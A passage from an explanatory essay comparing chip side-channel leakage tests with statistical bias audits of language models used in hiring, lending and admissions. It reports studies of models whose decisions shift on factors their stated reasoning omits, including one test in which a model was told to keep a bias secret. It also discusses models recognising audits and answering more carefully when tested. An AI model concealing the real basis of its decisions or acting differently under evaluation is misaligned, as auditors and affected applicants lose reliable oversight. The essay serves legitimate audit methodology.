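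New York City has a separate law, Local Law 144, that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. It took effect in July 2023, and Gao and colleagues still described it as a current requirement in June 2026. Under the city's 2023 rules, auditors must report each group's selection rate as a fraction of the highest group's. The four-fifths rule uses the same ratio, but the city did not set a minimum for tools to meet.

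### Testing for biases that nobody chose in advance

Gao and colleagues decided in advance to test race and gender. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had language models suggest what to test. This produced many more comparisons, so the choice of threshold mattered more.

They were looking for "unverbalized" biases, which are factors that change a model's decision but that the model does not give as a reason when it writes out its reasoning. They tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). Each model made decisions on 1,336 résumés, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The procedure for each task was:

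1. Show 30 representative cases to a language model, which suggests factors that might affect the decision, such as gender or formal writing.
2. Have a second model write two versions of each case, one that emphasises the factor and one that removes it. Another model rejects factors whose two versions also differ in other ways. This removed 42% of the candidates.
3. Get the tested model's decision on both versions, and apply McNemar's test to the discordant pairs.
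4. Drop the factor if the tested model gives it as a reason in more than 30% of the discordant pairs.
5. Repeat with more cases, starting with about 200 and doubling the number at each stage.

Arcuschin and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction to keep the family-wise error rate at 5%. They typically tested between 30 and 190 factors per model, so the p-value threshold for each factor was between about 0.0016 and 0.0003, which corresponds to 3.2 to 3.6 on TVLA's scale. They counted every factor that entered the statistical test, including those they later dropped. Leaving those out would have relaxed the threshold after they had seen some of the results.

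The procedure detected 52 effects, which ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaged 3.4:

| Task | Gender | Race, ethnicity and religion | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Five models favoured women | Five favoured Black-sounding names | QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers |
| Loans | Five favoured women | Claude Sonnet 4 and QwQ-32B favoured ethnic minorities, and Claude also favoured minority religions | Both Gemma models and Gemini favoured proficient English, and both Gemma models favoured formal writing |
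| Admissions | Three favoured women | Four favoured minorities | None |

Every gender effect favoured women and every race effect favoured the minority group, as in most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested. Some of the 52 effects come from different tests of the same bias. For hiring alone, the list includes six versions of the gender test, some of which changed pronouns while others changed first names or added words such as "male".

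In one of the loan cases, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two applications that had identical finances and differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model called the applicant's debts an insurmountable concern in one response and found that good credit outweighed them in the other, and it didn't mention religion in either. Over the whole test, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, with a p-value of 9.15 × 10⁻⁷. It cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

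A model missing from the table may still have the bias. In 83% of the combinations of model and factor with no reported effect, the factor did have a significant effect, but the model had mentioned the factor. Grok 4.1 Fast had no unverbalized biases in admissions mainly because it discussed applicants' demographics.

To check the procedure, Arcuschin and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour particular factors. In 40 cases they told it to keep the bias secret, and the procedure detected the bias in 34. In another 40 they told it to state the bias, and the procedure correctly filtered out all 40. When they repeated the loan test five times on Gemma 3 12B, they found a gender effect every time and an English proficiency effect four times. These effects are fairly repeatable, but a language model wrote the paired cases, and some may have differed in ways the quality check missed.

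### Why a third of the confidence intervals include zero

Arcuschin and colleagues also calculated a 95% confidence interval for each of the 52 effects. All 52 had passed a test much stricter than the 5% level, but only 35 of the intervals (67%) exclude zero. The other 17 effects therefore appear not to be significant even at the 5% level.

The intervals use the Agresti–Caffo method, which assumes two independent groups and so ignores the pairing in the data. McNemar's test, which determined whether an effect counted as detected, accounts for the pairing.

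The interval for Claude Sonnet 4's religion effect runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, which implies a standard error of about 1.7 points and puts the effect about 2.2 standard errors from zero. But the p-value from the paired test puts it 4.9 standard errors from zero. Gemma 3 12B's preference for African-American names in hiring was almost as large, at 3.3 points. Its interval runs from −0.2 to 6.8, which includes zero, but the paired evidence was strong enough to stop the test early.

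The paper presents the 67% figure as a sign that the effects are not just noise, but the paired p-values are better evidence of that. The sizes of the effects are less certain. Arcuschin and colleagues call them lower bounds, because a strict threshold discards borderline cases. For the effects that pass, however, the estimates are probably too large, because an effect is more likely to cross a high threshold when chance has exaggerated it. Stopping as soon as it crosses increases this bias.

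### Stopping early with and without a correction

Arcuschin and colleagues checked their results after every stage, usually four to six times. To allow for this, they used a method from clinical trials named after its inventors, O'Brien and Fleming. It sets a very high threshold at first and lowers it as data accumulate:

threshold at this stage = final threshold / √(fraction of cases used so far)

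If the final threshold is 3.3, a result has to reach 6.6 after a quarter of the cases or 4.7 after half of them to end the test early.

Once a factor had at least 25 discordant pairs, they also simulated the rest of its test and dropped the factor if its chance of reaching significance was below 1%. Dropping factors this way cannot create a false positive, though it can occasionally miss a real effect. Together, the two rules saved about a third of the queries.

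The laboratory that first tried TVLA in 2011 did not raise the threshold when it looked at its data early. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found that uncorrected early looks make false alarms more likely. TVLA has some protection against this because 4.5 is strict for a single point and a leak has to appear in a second set of traces. An audit with one set of data and a final threshold near 2 or 3 has much less protection.

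A TVLA laboratory can stop a test early only to fail a device. Arcuschin and colleagues could stop early either to flag a factor or to drop it, because they were screening many factors and could use the saved queries to test the rest.

### Published results on TVLA's scale

For McNemar's test, the square root of χ² is on the same scale as t. The table shows this square root for the counts that Gao and colleagues published, with a positive sign where the model favoured White or male names and a negative sign where it favoured Black or female names.

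| Model | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +13.6 | +18.2 |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.7 | −5.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.8 | +0.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −1.3 | −5.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −1.7 | −39.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −2.0 | −0.2 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −2.3 | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | −4.8 | −19.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −5.3 | −14.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −5.3 | −4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −6.8 | −5.8 |
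| Gemma-4-31B | −6.8 | −2.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | −10.2 | −6.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −12.0 | −5.0 |

Eight of the race results exceed 4.5 in magnitude. The same eight remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for fourteen models, which corresponds to a threshold of 2.9. No race or gender result has a magnitude between 2.9 and 4.5, so using TVLA's threshold instead of the corrected one would not have changed which results count as significant. The uncorrected threshold would have added three: Grok and Gemini on race, and Gemma on gender.

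TVLA's full rule counts a result as a leak only if t crosses 4.5 in two separate sets of data. Splitting the hiring audit's data in half would divide a typical t by about 1.4. GPT-4o-mini's t for race would fall from 4.8 to about 3.4 in each half, so the model would probably pass. GPT-3.5-turbo's would be about 9.6, still above the threshold.

The smaller samples in Arcuschin and colleagues' *Biases in the Blind Spot* produced results closer to TVLA's threshold of 4.5. The published p-values convert to test statistics of about 7.3 for Claude Sonnet 4's preference for ethnic minorities in loan decisions, 5.0 for QwQ-32B's preference for Spanish speakers and 4.9 for Claude's religion effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured women in admissions by 4.3 points, a larger effect than the religion one. The study counts this as a detected bias, but its p-value of 1.19 × 10⁻⁴ converts to only about 3.8, which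 is below TVLA's threshold.

All these conversions treat the pairs as independent, although the hiring audit reused the same names across postings.

### What a threshold of 4.5 would cost an audit

GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in 1,396 of its 24,024 pairs. With that many discordant pairs, t is above 4.5 only if one group wins at least 170 more of them than the other, a gap of about 0.7 percentage points. At the 5% level, a gap of about 0.3 points is enough.

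The difference is small here because the audit was large. Arcuschin and colleagues calculated that if a fifth of the pairs were discordant, their smaller tests, with 1,600 pairs, would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 3.1 points at the 5% level or 4.6 points at a p-value of 0.001. The same formula gives about 6.0 points for a threshold of 4.5, which is as large as the largest effect they found.

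Detecting the same gap with 80% power takes about 3.6 times as many pairs at a threshold of 4.5 as at the 5% level. A chip tester might collect the extra data by leaving the oscilloscope running overnight, but an auditor may have to pay for every query and may run out of suitable cases. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note that developers often use only 10 to 50 test cases when experts have to judge the answers.

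TVLA also needs a stricter threshold because it makes so many comparisons. Over 100,000 time points, a chip with no leak produces about 0.7 crossings of 4.5 on average in one set of traces. Fourteen comparisons at the 5% level also produce 0.7 false positives on average, so the two thresholds are about equally strict when measured by false positives per evaluation. Applying 4.5 to fourteen comparisons would reduce the expected number of false positives to about 0.0001 but would miss many more small effects.

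A strict threshold could still make sense for an audit with few comparisons if a false accusation would be very harmful. But the usual reason for choosing 4.5 is that traces are long, which does not apply to an audit that gets a single "yes" or "no" from each application.

### Checking the evidence after every answer

The O'Brien–Fleming method requires the auditor to know the maximum number of cases in advance. An auditor who monitors a model in use may not know this, and may want to check the results every day. Zhou and colleagues point out that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value is certain to find a significant result eventually, even when there is no effect.

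Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that allows unlimited checking. An imaginary gambler who suspects that a model is unfair starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new pair of outputs:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(A − B))

A and B are the model's outputs for one person from each group, for example 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The gambler chooses λ, the size and direction of the bet, using only earlier results. If λ is 0.5, the gambler's wealth grows by half when only the person from group A gets a "yes" and shrinks by half when only the person from group B does. It doesn't change when both get the same answer.

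If the model treats the groups equally on average, no choice of λ gives the gambler an advantage. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the gambler's wealth reaches 1/α is then at most α, however long the game lasts. At a false positive rate of 5%, the auditor can stop and report a difference as soon as the wealth reaches 20. To match the false positive rate of a single comparison at 4.5, the wealth would have to reach about 147,000.

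Chugg and colleagues compared this betting test with repeated permutation tests on data about credit defaults, the US census and health insurance. Repeating the permutation test without a correction sometimes detected unfairness sooner, but only with a false positive rate of around 50% or more. A correction that halved the permitted error rate after each batch prevented these excess false positives when the data were stable, but it usually took longer than betting to detect a real difference. The betting test also kept its error rate under control when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through.

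Zhou and colleagues extend the approach to auditors who choose each new case based on earlier answers. Their null hypothesis is that a model reaches a minimum level of performance in every sufficiently large subgroup. After each answer, the simplest version of their test multiplies the evidence against this hypothesis by the answer's probability under poor performance divided by its probability at the minimum level.

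Suppose a model must be right at least 90% of the time, and the auditor suspects it is right only 70% of the time for one group. Each wrong answer multiplies the evidence by 0.3/0.1, or 3, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Three wrong answers at the start bring the evidence to 27, above the limit of 20 for a 5% error rate. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. Results come this quickly only when the failures are severe, so an auditor would still need many observations to find a gap of 2 percentage points.

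### Testing against a tolerance

Most of these tests check whether a difference is exactly zero. An auditor can instead test whether it exceeds some tolerance, measuring t from that tolerance rather than from zero. Claude 3 Haiku's gender gap was 5.80 points, with a 95% interval from 5.48 to 6.12. If the tolerance were 5 points, only the excess of 0.80 would count as evidence. That excess is about 4.9 standard errors, so the model would still fail at TVLA's threshold. No other gap Gao and colleagues measured exceeded 5 points, so GPT-3.5-turbo would pass on race despite its t of 13.6.

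Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness*, derived a tolerance from the four-fifths rule. Their test looks for changes to people's data that should not matter but make the model perform worse. It then divides the model's error on the altered data by its error on the original. The limit for the average ratio is 1.25, the reciprocal of four-fifths. The model fails only if the lower end of a confidence interval is above 1.25, so uncertainty counts in the model's favour. The four-fifths rule comes from law, where it applies to selection rates rather than a model's errors.

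Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, combined a tolerance with repeated checking. After each query, their test compares how well two explanations fit the results so far:

Λ = log(best fit with a gap above the tolerance / best fit with a gap within it)

The auditor reports a violation if Λ rises to 2.77 and compliance if it falls to −1.56. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, or before the available cases run out, the audit is inconclusive. TVLA has no inconclusive result, because any device that does not fail passes.

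They set the tolerance at 5 points and tested models that predict whether people earn more than $50,000. The first measure was the gap between the shares of men and women for whom a model predicted a high income. The second was the same gap among people who really did have a high income. They ran each audit 20 times:

| Measure | True gap (points) | Average queries | Correct verdict | Inconclusive |
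|---|---|---|---|---|
| All people | 17.2 | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| All people | 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| High earners | 7.5 | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |
| High earners | 2.0 | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |
| High earners | 0.9 | 1,257 | 90% | 0% |

When the gap was far above the tolerance, the audit needed only about a twentieth of the 4,000 queries. As the gap approached 5 points, the audit took longer and often reached no verdict. In the last row, the remaining 10% of audit runs wrongly reported a violation by a model that complied. A single test after 4,000 queries, or 3,362 where the cases ran out first, gave the correct verdict in 95% to 100% of runs, which was more often than the audit did when the gap was near 5 points.

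Chugg and colleagues' tolerance version of the betting test has the same difficulty. Their upper bound on the expected number of observations grows with 1/(gap − tolerance)². If the real gap is 6 points, testing against a tolerance of 5 instead of zero raises the bound by a factor of at least 36.

The stopping values of 2.77 and −1.56 come from a formula for simpler tests, and Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim that they guarantee particular error rates. The betting test does have such a guarantee. Pitsiorlas and colleagues also used records of different people instead of matched pairs, so the gaps they report are differences in outcomes between the sexes and do not isolate the effect of sex.

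The choice of measure can matter as much as the tolerance. One of their models, trained to predict high incomes equally often for men and women, had a gap of only 0.4 points overall but 32 points among people who actually had high incomes.

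## What does passing or failing such a test show?

A chip that fails TVLA uses power in a way that depends on its data, and a hiring model that fails a paired audit gives answers that depend on a name. Neither result shows how much damage the dependence could do. A pass is harder to interpret, because there may be no dependence, or the test may have measured the wrong thing or collected too little data.

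### From a detected leak to a stolen key

Basu Roy, Bhasin and colleagues, in *CC meets FIPS*, point out that a failed t-test may or may not lead to a successful attack. The t-statistic can't settle this alone because it grows with the number of traces. They therefore convert it into a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the variation in power use that comes from the data with the variation that comes from noise. For a specific test with two groups of equal size, their formulas simplify to:

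SNR = t² / n

Here n is the total number of traces. A t of 4.5 corresponds to an SNR of about 0.002 with 10,000 traces and 0.00002 with a million. The chip fails in both cases, but the leak, as measured by SNR, is a hundred times weaker in the second.

An attacker usually targets a whole byte of the key. Basu Roy and colleagues run a specific test for each of the 256 values of an internal byte and combine the results into one SNR. From this they calculate the success rate, the probability that an attack with a given number of traces finds the right key byte. This calculation also needs a leakage model, an assumption about how power use depends on the internal byte (for example, that it rises with the number of 1 bits). The model determines how easily an attacker can tell the right key guess from the wrong ones.

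They compared these predictions with real attacks on a smart card running unprotected AES. The predictions were accurate when the SNR was about 0.7. When they added noise to lower the SNR to about 0.15, the predictions were worse, especially at a moment when power use did not simply follow the number of 1s. A leakage model that gave each bit its own weight largely fixed this.

The conversion is impractical for the fixed-versus-random test because it would require the t-statistic for every possible fixed input, and AES has 2¹²⁸ of them. The test that catches the widest range of leaks therefore tells an evaluator the least about an attack. To estimate the success rate, the evaluator has to choose an internal value and a leakage model, which takes the kind of expertise that TVLA was meant to make unnecessary. The conversion also covers only leaks in the average, so it does not help with Standaert's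 masked design, which looks safe under TVLA but is easy to break.

### From a detected effect to harm

Bias auditors have no equivalent of the success rate. The consequences of a name effect depend on how an employer uses the model's output and how many applicants are borderline.

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) show that an effect can look very different on two measures. They gave invented profiles of job candidates, borrowers and patients to three Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B. Each profile appeared under six names, each signalling a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman, and the models returned a decision and a score. The researchers used a permutation test on 34 combinations of model, task and instructions. After a correction for multiple testing, the scores depended on the names in four combinations, all in hiring, and White men's names had the lowest average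 score in each.

The gap between the highest and lowest groups was 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. But in one of the four combinations, Claude Sonnet advanced White men in 24 of 48 decisions and Black women in 31 of 48, a ratio of 0.77, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

Neither figure shows how many real applicants would lose a job. The difference in decisions is seven out of 48, and the researchers chose the 24 hiring profiles to range from clearly strong to clearly weak. Claude Haiku advanced 99.3% of the strong candidates, 50.7% of the borderline ones and 0.2% of the weak ones, so a name could change few outcomes except among borderline candidates. An employer with few borderline applicants would probably see a smaller gap. Morla and colleagues call the ratio a screening statistic, not a finding of adverse impact.

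A laboratory can check a predicted success rate by attacking the chip, and nobody will dispute whether the attack found the key. An auditor with access to an employer's records could count how many decisions changed because of a name, but people could still disagree about which differences were harmful or unlawful.

Sometimes an apparent disparity comes from a mistake in the test. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between the results of two identical requests. The ratio was about 2.4, which they read as a substantial disparity. But the range of six random draws from a bell curve averages 2.53 standard deviations, and the difference between two draws averages 1.13, so the expected ratio is about 2.25 even if names make no difference.

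### What the test did not cover

Whitnall and Oswald distinguish between certifying that a device is vulnerable and certifying that it is secure. One real leak is enough to show vulnerability, but a claim of security requires a convincing search for all the leaks that matter. They borrow the idea of coverage from software testing, where it can mean the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. Their questions about chips have rough counterparts in bias audits:

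| | Chip | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Keys and plaintexts, with 2²⁵⁶ combinations for AES-128 | Cases, names, prompts and languages |
| Internal values | Every value that an attacker might target | Every protected attribute, alone and in combination |
| Forms of leakage | Changes in the average, the spread or combinations of points | Changes in decisions, scores, rankings or wording |
| Channels | Power, timing, temperature, light and sound | Answers and actions |

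Whitnall and Oswald considered the coverage of the 2016 ISO standard quite limited. For instance, the standard used one key to represent all the others and tested only for differences in averages.

AgentFairBench does not test age or disability, and it has no Asian names. It also can't separate ethnicity from perceived immigration status, because models tend to read its Hispanic names as foreign-born. When two models rated the names without any profile, one took the Hispanic names to be foreign-born in 70% of ratings and the other in 100%, compared with at most 10% for the Black and White names.

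Language matters too. Leininger and colleagues' finding about German résumés depended on a gendered word for "specialist", which has no equivalent in English.

Some tasks make a difference hard to detect. Claude Haiku approved 94% of borderline loan applications, so a name could seldom turn a refusal into an approval. Llama approved 56%, so finding no difference in its loan decisions is more informative. The clinician who reviewed the triage cases objected that triage gives patients a priority and does not turn them away, so a yes-or-no decision was a poor match for the real task.

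Morla and colleagues were mainly interested in actions, since a model might answer questions about race even-handedly and still make different decisions about people of different races. Some instructions told the models to decide at once, to reason first, or to imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptical reviewer. Others let them request more information. The differences between groups did not grow steadily as the instructions became more elaborate, and the models did not request information significantly more often for any group.

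But every decision came from a single request to the model, and any model response requesting more information went unanswered. The audit therefore covers a model's stated decisions, not what an agent does over many steps with real tools, so Morla and colleagues describe a pass as necessary but not sufficient evidence of fairness.

### Rating, deciding and ranking

The form of the question can also affect the result. In a benchmark on charitable aid, Lukk found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but ranked some of those applicants lower when comparing requests side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage.

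The study took 12 profiles for each task from AgentFairBench and combined each with 40 names, five for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each application from 1 to 5 and made a yes-or-no decision about it. They also ranked applications in sets of four, with ties allowed. Including follow-up experiments, the study took 40,726 requests.

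Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons. In each task and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men. None of the 36 differences was significant after correction, and the reversal did not appear. The table shows some of the differences between Black and White applicants, where a positive number means a result in favour of Black applicants. The ranking figure includes data that they collected later.

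| Task and format | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating | +0.047 points | 0.002 to 0.092 |
| Lending, rating | +0.045 points | 0.016 to 0.074 |
| Triage, rating | +0.003 points | −0.015 to 0.021 |
| Hiring, decision | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to 0.2 |
| Hiring, ranking | +0.008 positions | −0.044 to 0.060 |

The ratings for hiring and lending suggest a small advantage for Black applicants. The lending difference is about three standard errors from zero, which would be significant in a study with one comparison but not with 36. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore describe the hiring advantage as below the correction threshold, not as zero. When they reran two models with reasoning switched on, the hiring advantage fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, though they treat this result as exploratory.

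Being listed first also moved a candidate up the ranking by 0.11 positions on average, a standardised effect of 0.094. The largest demographic effect on rankings was 0.049. The confidence interval for the difference between these two effects includes zero, so the data do not establish that order matters more. The paper's claim that verdicts "reflect audit construction more than demographic bias" goes further than this comparison supports. Each racial group appeared equally often in each position, so the order effect could not create a false difference between groups.

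A follow-up experiment shows how easily an audit can produce a spurious difference. With reworded instructions, Black applicants' ratings at first seemed to be 0.32 points lower. But the schedule had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. Under the original wording, these averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the applications with White names. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to about 0.01.

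### When a model recognises the audit

A chip under TVLA encrypts the prescribed input like any other, unless the vendor has built it to behave differently during tests. A language model may be able to detect from a prompt that it is being tested. If it then takes more care than usual, a pass shows how it behaves in audits but may not show how it behaves in ordinary use. Vohra and Ravikiran cite research in which models often detected evaluations and answered more carefully when prompts resembled benchmarks.

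To measure recognition, the researchers started a new session, showed each model a request it had received earlier, and asked what the request was for. Sometimes the model chose from a list of purposes that included a test of fairness, and sometimes it answered in its own words.

| Four applications to rank | Called a fairness test, from a list | Called a fairness test, in own words | Ranked as ties |
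|---|---|---|---|
| Same profile, names from four racial groups | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Same profile, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Different profiles, names from four racial groups | 70% | 2% | 0% |
| Different profiles, names from one group | 74% | 5% | 0% |

The list seems to have suggested the answer, because the models chose "fairness test" for 74% of the sets in which every name came from the same group. The models' answers in their own words are probably a better guide, and by that measure the models recognised nearly all the transparent audits and very few of the disguised ones.

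The models may have tied the applications because they recognised the test and hid a preference, or because a tie is a reasonable answer when four applications are identical. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, which fits the second explanation. The experiment can't separate the two, because the models tied every set of identical profiles and recognised almost all of them. Ties also don't show which group a model would favour if it had to choose, so Vohra and Ravikiran based all their ranking estimates on the disguised sets.

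Many paired audits, including the one by Gao and colleagues, show a model one application at a time. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models about single applications, none mentioned a fairness test in describing the request. This makes it less of a concern that models will recognize such audits as tests, although a model's account of a request is not direct evidence of what influenced its answer.

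### A question can be too blunt to reveal a difference

An audit can use a suitable case but ask for the answer in a format that hardly responds to any change in the case. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested this in *Can AI Judge You?* by varying qualifications, which should affect a hiring decision. They wrote résumés for 14 jobs, then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones, which gave 210 résumés. Four open models judged them in six formats: a yes-or-no decision, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés and a ranking of four.

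Of the first three formats, the 0 to 100 score responded most reliably to the changes. For one software job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications, and rose to 81.2 when it gained three preferred ones. Its yes-or-no answer, however, was "yes" for every version every time. An audit that changed only the name on this résumé and asked for a yes or no would probably find no difference, but that result would be almost worthless because the answer didn't change even when the qualifications did. A TVLA laboratory has a similar problem if it can't detect even the cipher's known input in its traces.

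Order affected the results again when the models compared résumés side by side. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked it less than half the time when it came first. In sets of four, the strongest résumé did best when it was listed last, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran found a small advantage for being listed first. An auditor therefore can't assume the order effect will have the same direction in another model or format.

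Roy and colleagues also compared Indian surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have special protection under India's constitution, with other Indian surnames. They found no significant difference in scores or shortlisting and reported "little or no bias" across their name tests.

However, some individual pairs differed sharply. When the same résumé was missing two qualifications, GPT-OSS-120B scored it 55 under "Pooja Nadar", the name with the protected group's surname, and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". It had scored the complete version 85 under both names. For another job, Nemotron gave the protected surname a score 23 points higher. Roy and colleagues picked out these pairs after seeing the results, so chance may explain part of the gaps. But a group average near zero does not show that names never affect scores.

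### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no difference, but usually also with a range of other differences. In the earlier example with 1,000 traces in each group, t was about 2.2, so the chip passed. But a confidence interval for the difference, based on TVLA's threshold of 4.5, runs from about −0.2 to 0.6. The true difference could be zero or three times the 0.2 that the laboratory measured.

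A bare pass therefore rewards poor measurement. Noisy equipment or a small sample lowers t and makes a pass more likely. Bache (2021), in *Assessment and Prevention of Side-Channel Leakage*, proposes reporting a confidence interval for the size of the difference at each time point. In simplified form, it runs from

standard error × (|t| − c) to standard error × (|t| + c)

where c is the threshold for t, and a negative lower limit becomes zero. A lower limit above zero means the same as a failed t-test. The upper limit is the new information, because it shows how large a leak could still be present. Noisier measurements raise the upper limit, so a poor set-up no longer makes the chip look better.

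Bache tried this on a masked AES design, with traces of 69,062 points. Keeping 99% confidence across all the points together required a t threshold of 5.26. With 2 million traces, the t-test detected no leak in the averages, but the confidence intervals already put an upper limit on the size of any leak at each point. With 3 million traces, the t-test detected a leak, and 150 million gave a precise estimate of its size. A laboratory that stopped at 2 million would have passed a leaking chip under the t-test, whereas with Bache's method it would have reported an upper limit on the leak.

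The laboratory can also use the method to decide when to stop measuring. If it decides in advance how large a leak it will accept, it can fail the chip once a lower limit exceeds that level, or pass it once all the upper limits fall below it. The limits apply only to the kinds of difference the laboratory tested, and they do not convert directly into an attacker's chance of success.

### Equivalence tests

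An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that the difference is at least as large as a chosen margin. The model passes only if the data are strong enough to reject this assumption. At the 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval has to lie within the margin. The interval is 90% because the test allows a 5% risk of error in each direction. Unlike in the usual test, too little data makes a pass less likely.

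Vohra and Ravikiran used margins of 0.090 rating points and 0.067 ranking positions, the sizes of two effects in Lukk's aid benchmark. For hiring ratings, the end of the 90% interval farther from zero was 0.084, just inside the 0.090 margin (p = 0.029). The 95% interval for the same difference excluded zero, which is compatible with the first result because a difference can be real and still be smaller than the margin.

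The hiring rankings show what the test adds to an ordinary significance test. In the original data, the difference between Black and White applicants could have been as large as 0.174 positions, well outside the margin. Vohra and Ravikiran then collected another 3,000 rankings, which lowered that limit to 0.052 (p = 0.013). The difference was not significant either time, but only the larger sample ruled out one of the size Lukk found. Vohra and Ravikiran disclose that they decided to collect more data after seeing the first result, which makes the evidence weaker than if they had fixed the sample size in advance.

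The tests could not rule out a difference as large as the margin in the lending and triage rankings. The smallest differences they could reliably detect were larger than the margin, at 0.132 positions for lending and 0.232 for triage.

The margins also came from earlier research, not from a judgement about what would matter to applicants. A difference of 0.08 points on a five-point scale may be trivial if an employer only glances at the ratings, but it could matter to an applicant just below a strict cut-off.

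Auditors can also learn how much a pass shows by planting a known bias and checking whether the audit detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. They estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not distinguish disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. The audit could therefore detect large disparities, but not ones as small as those in dispute.

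Morla and colleagues simulated their test to estimate how often it would detect a shift in one group's scores. In hiring, it would detect a shift of 0.8 standard deviations in 98% of experiments and a shift of 0.5 in 66%, where the standard deviation measures variation between identical requests. For lending and triage, which had fewer profiles, the figures for Claude Haiku were 92% and 48%. Haiku's clean results on those two tasks are therefore good evidence against a large effect on scores, but the test could easily have missed a moderate one.
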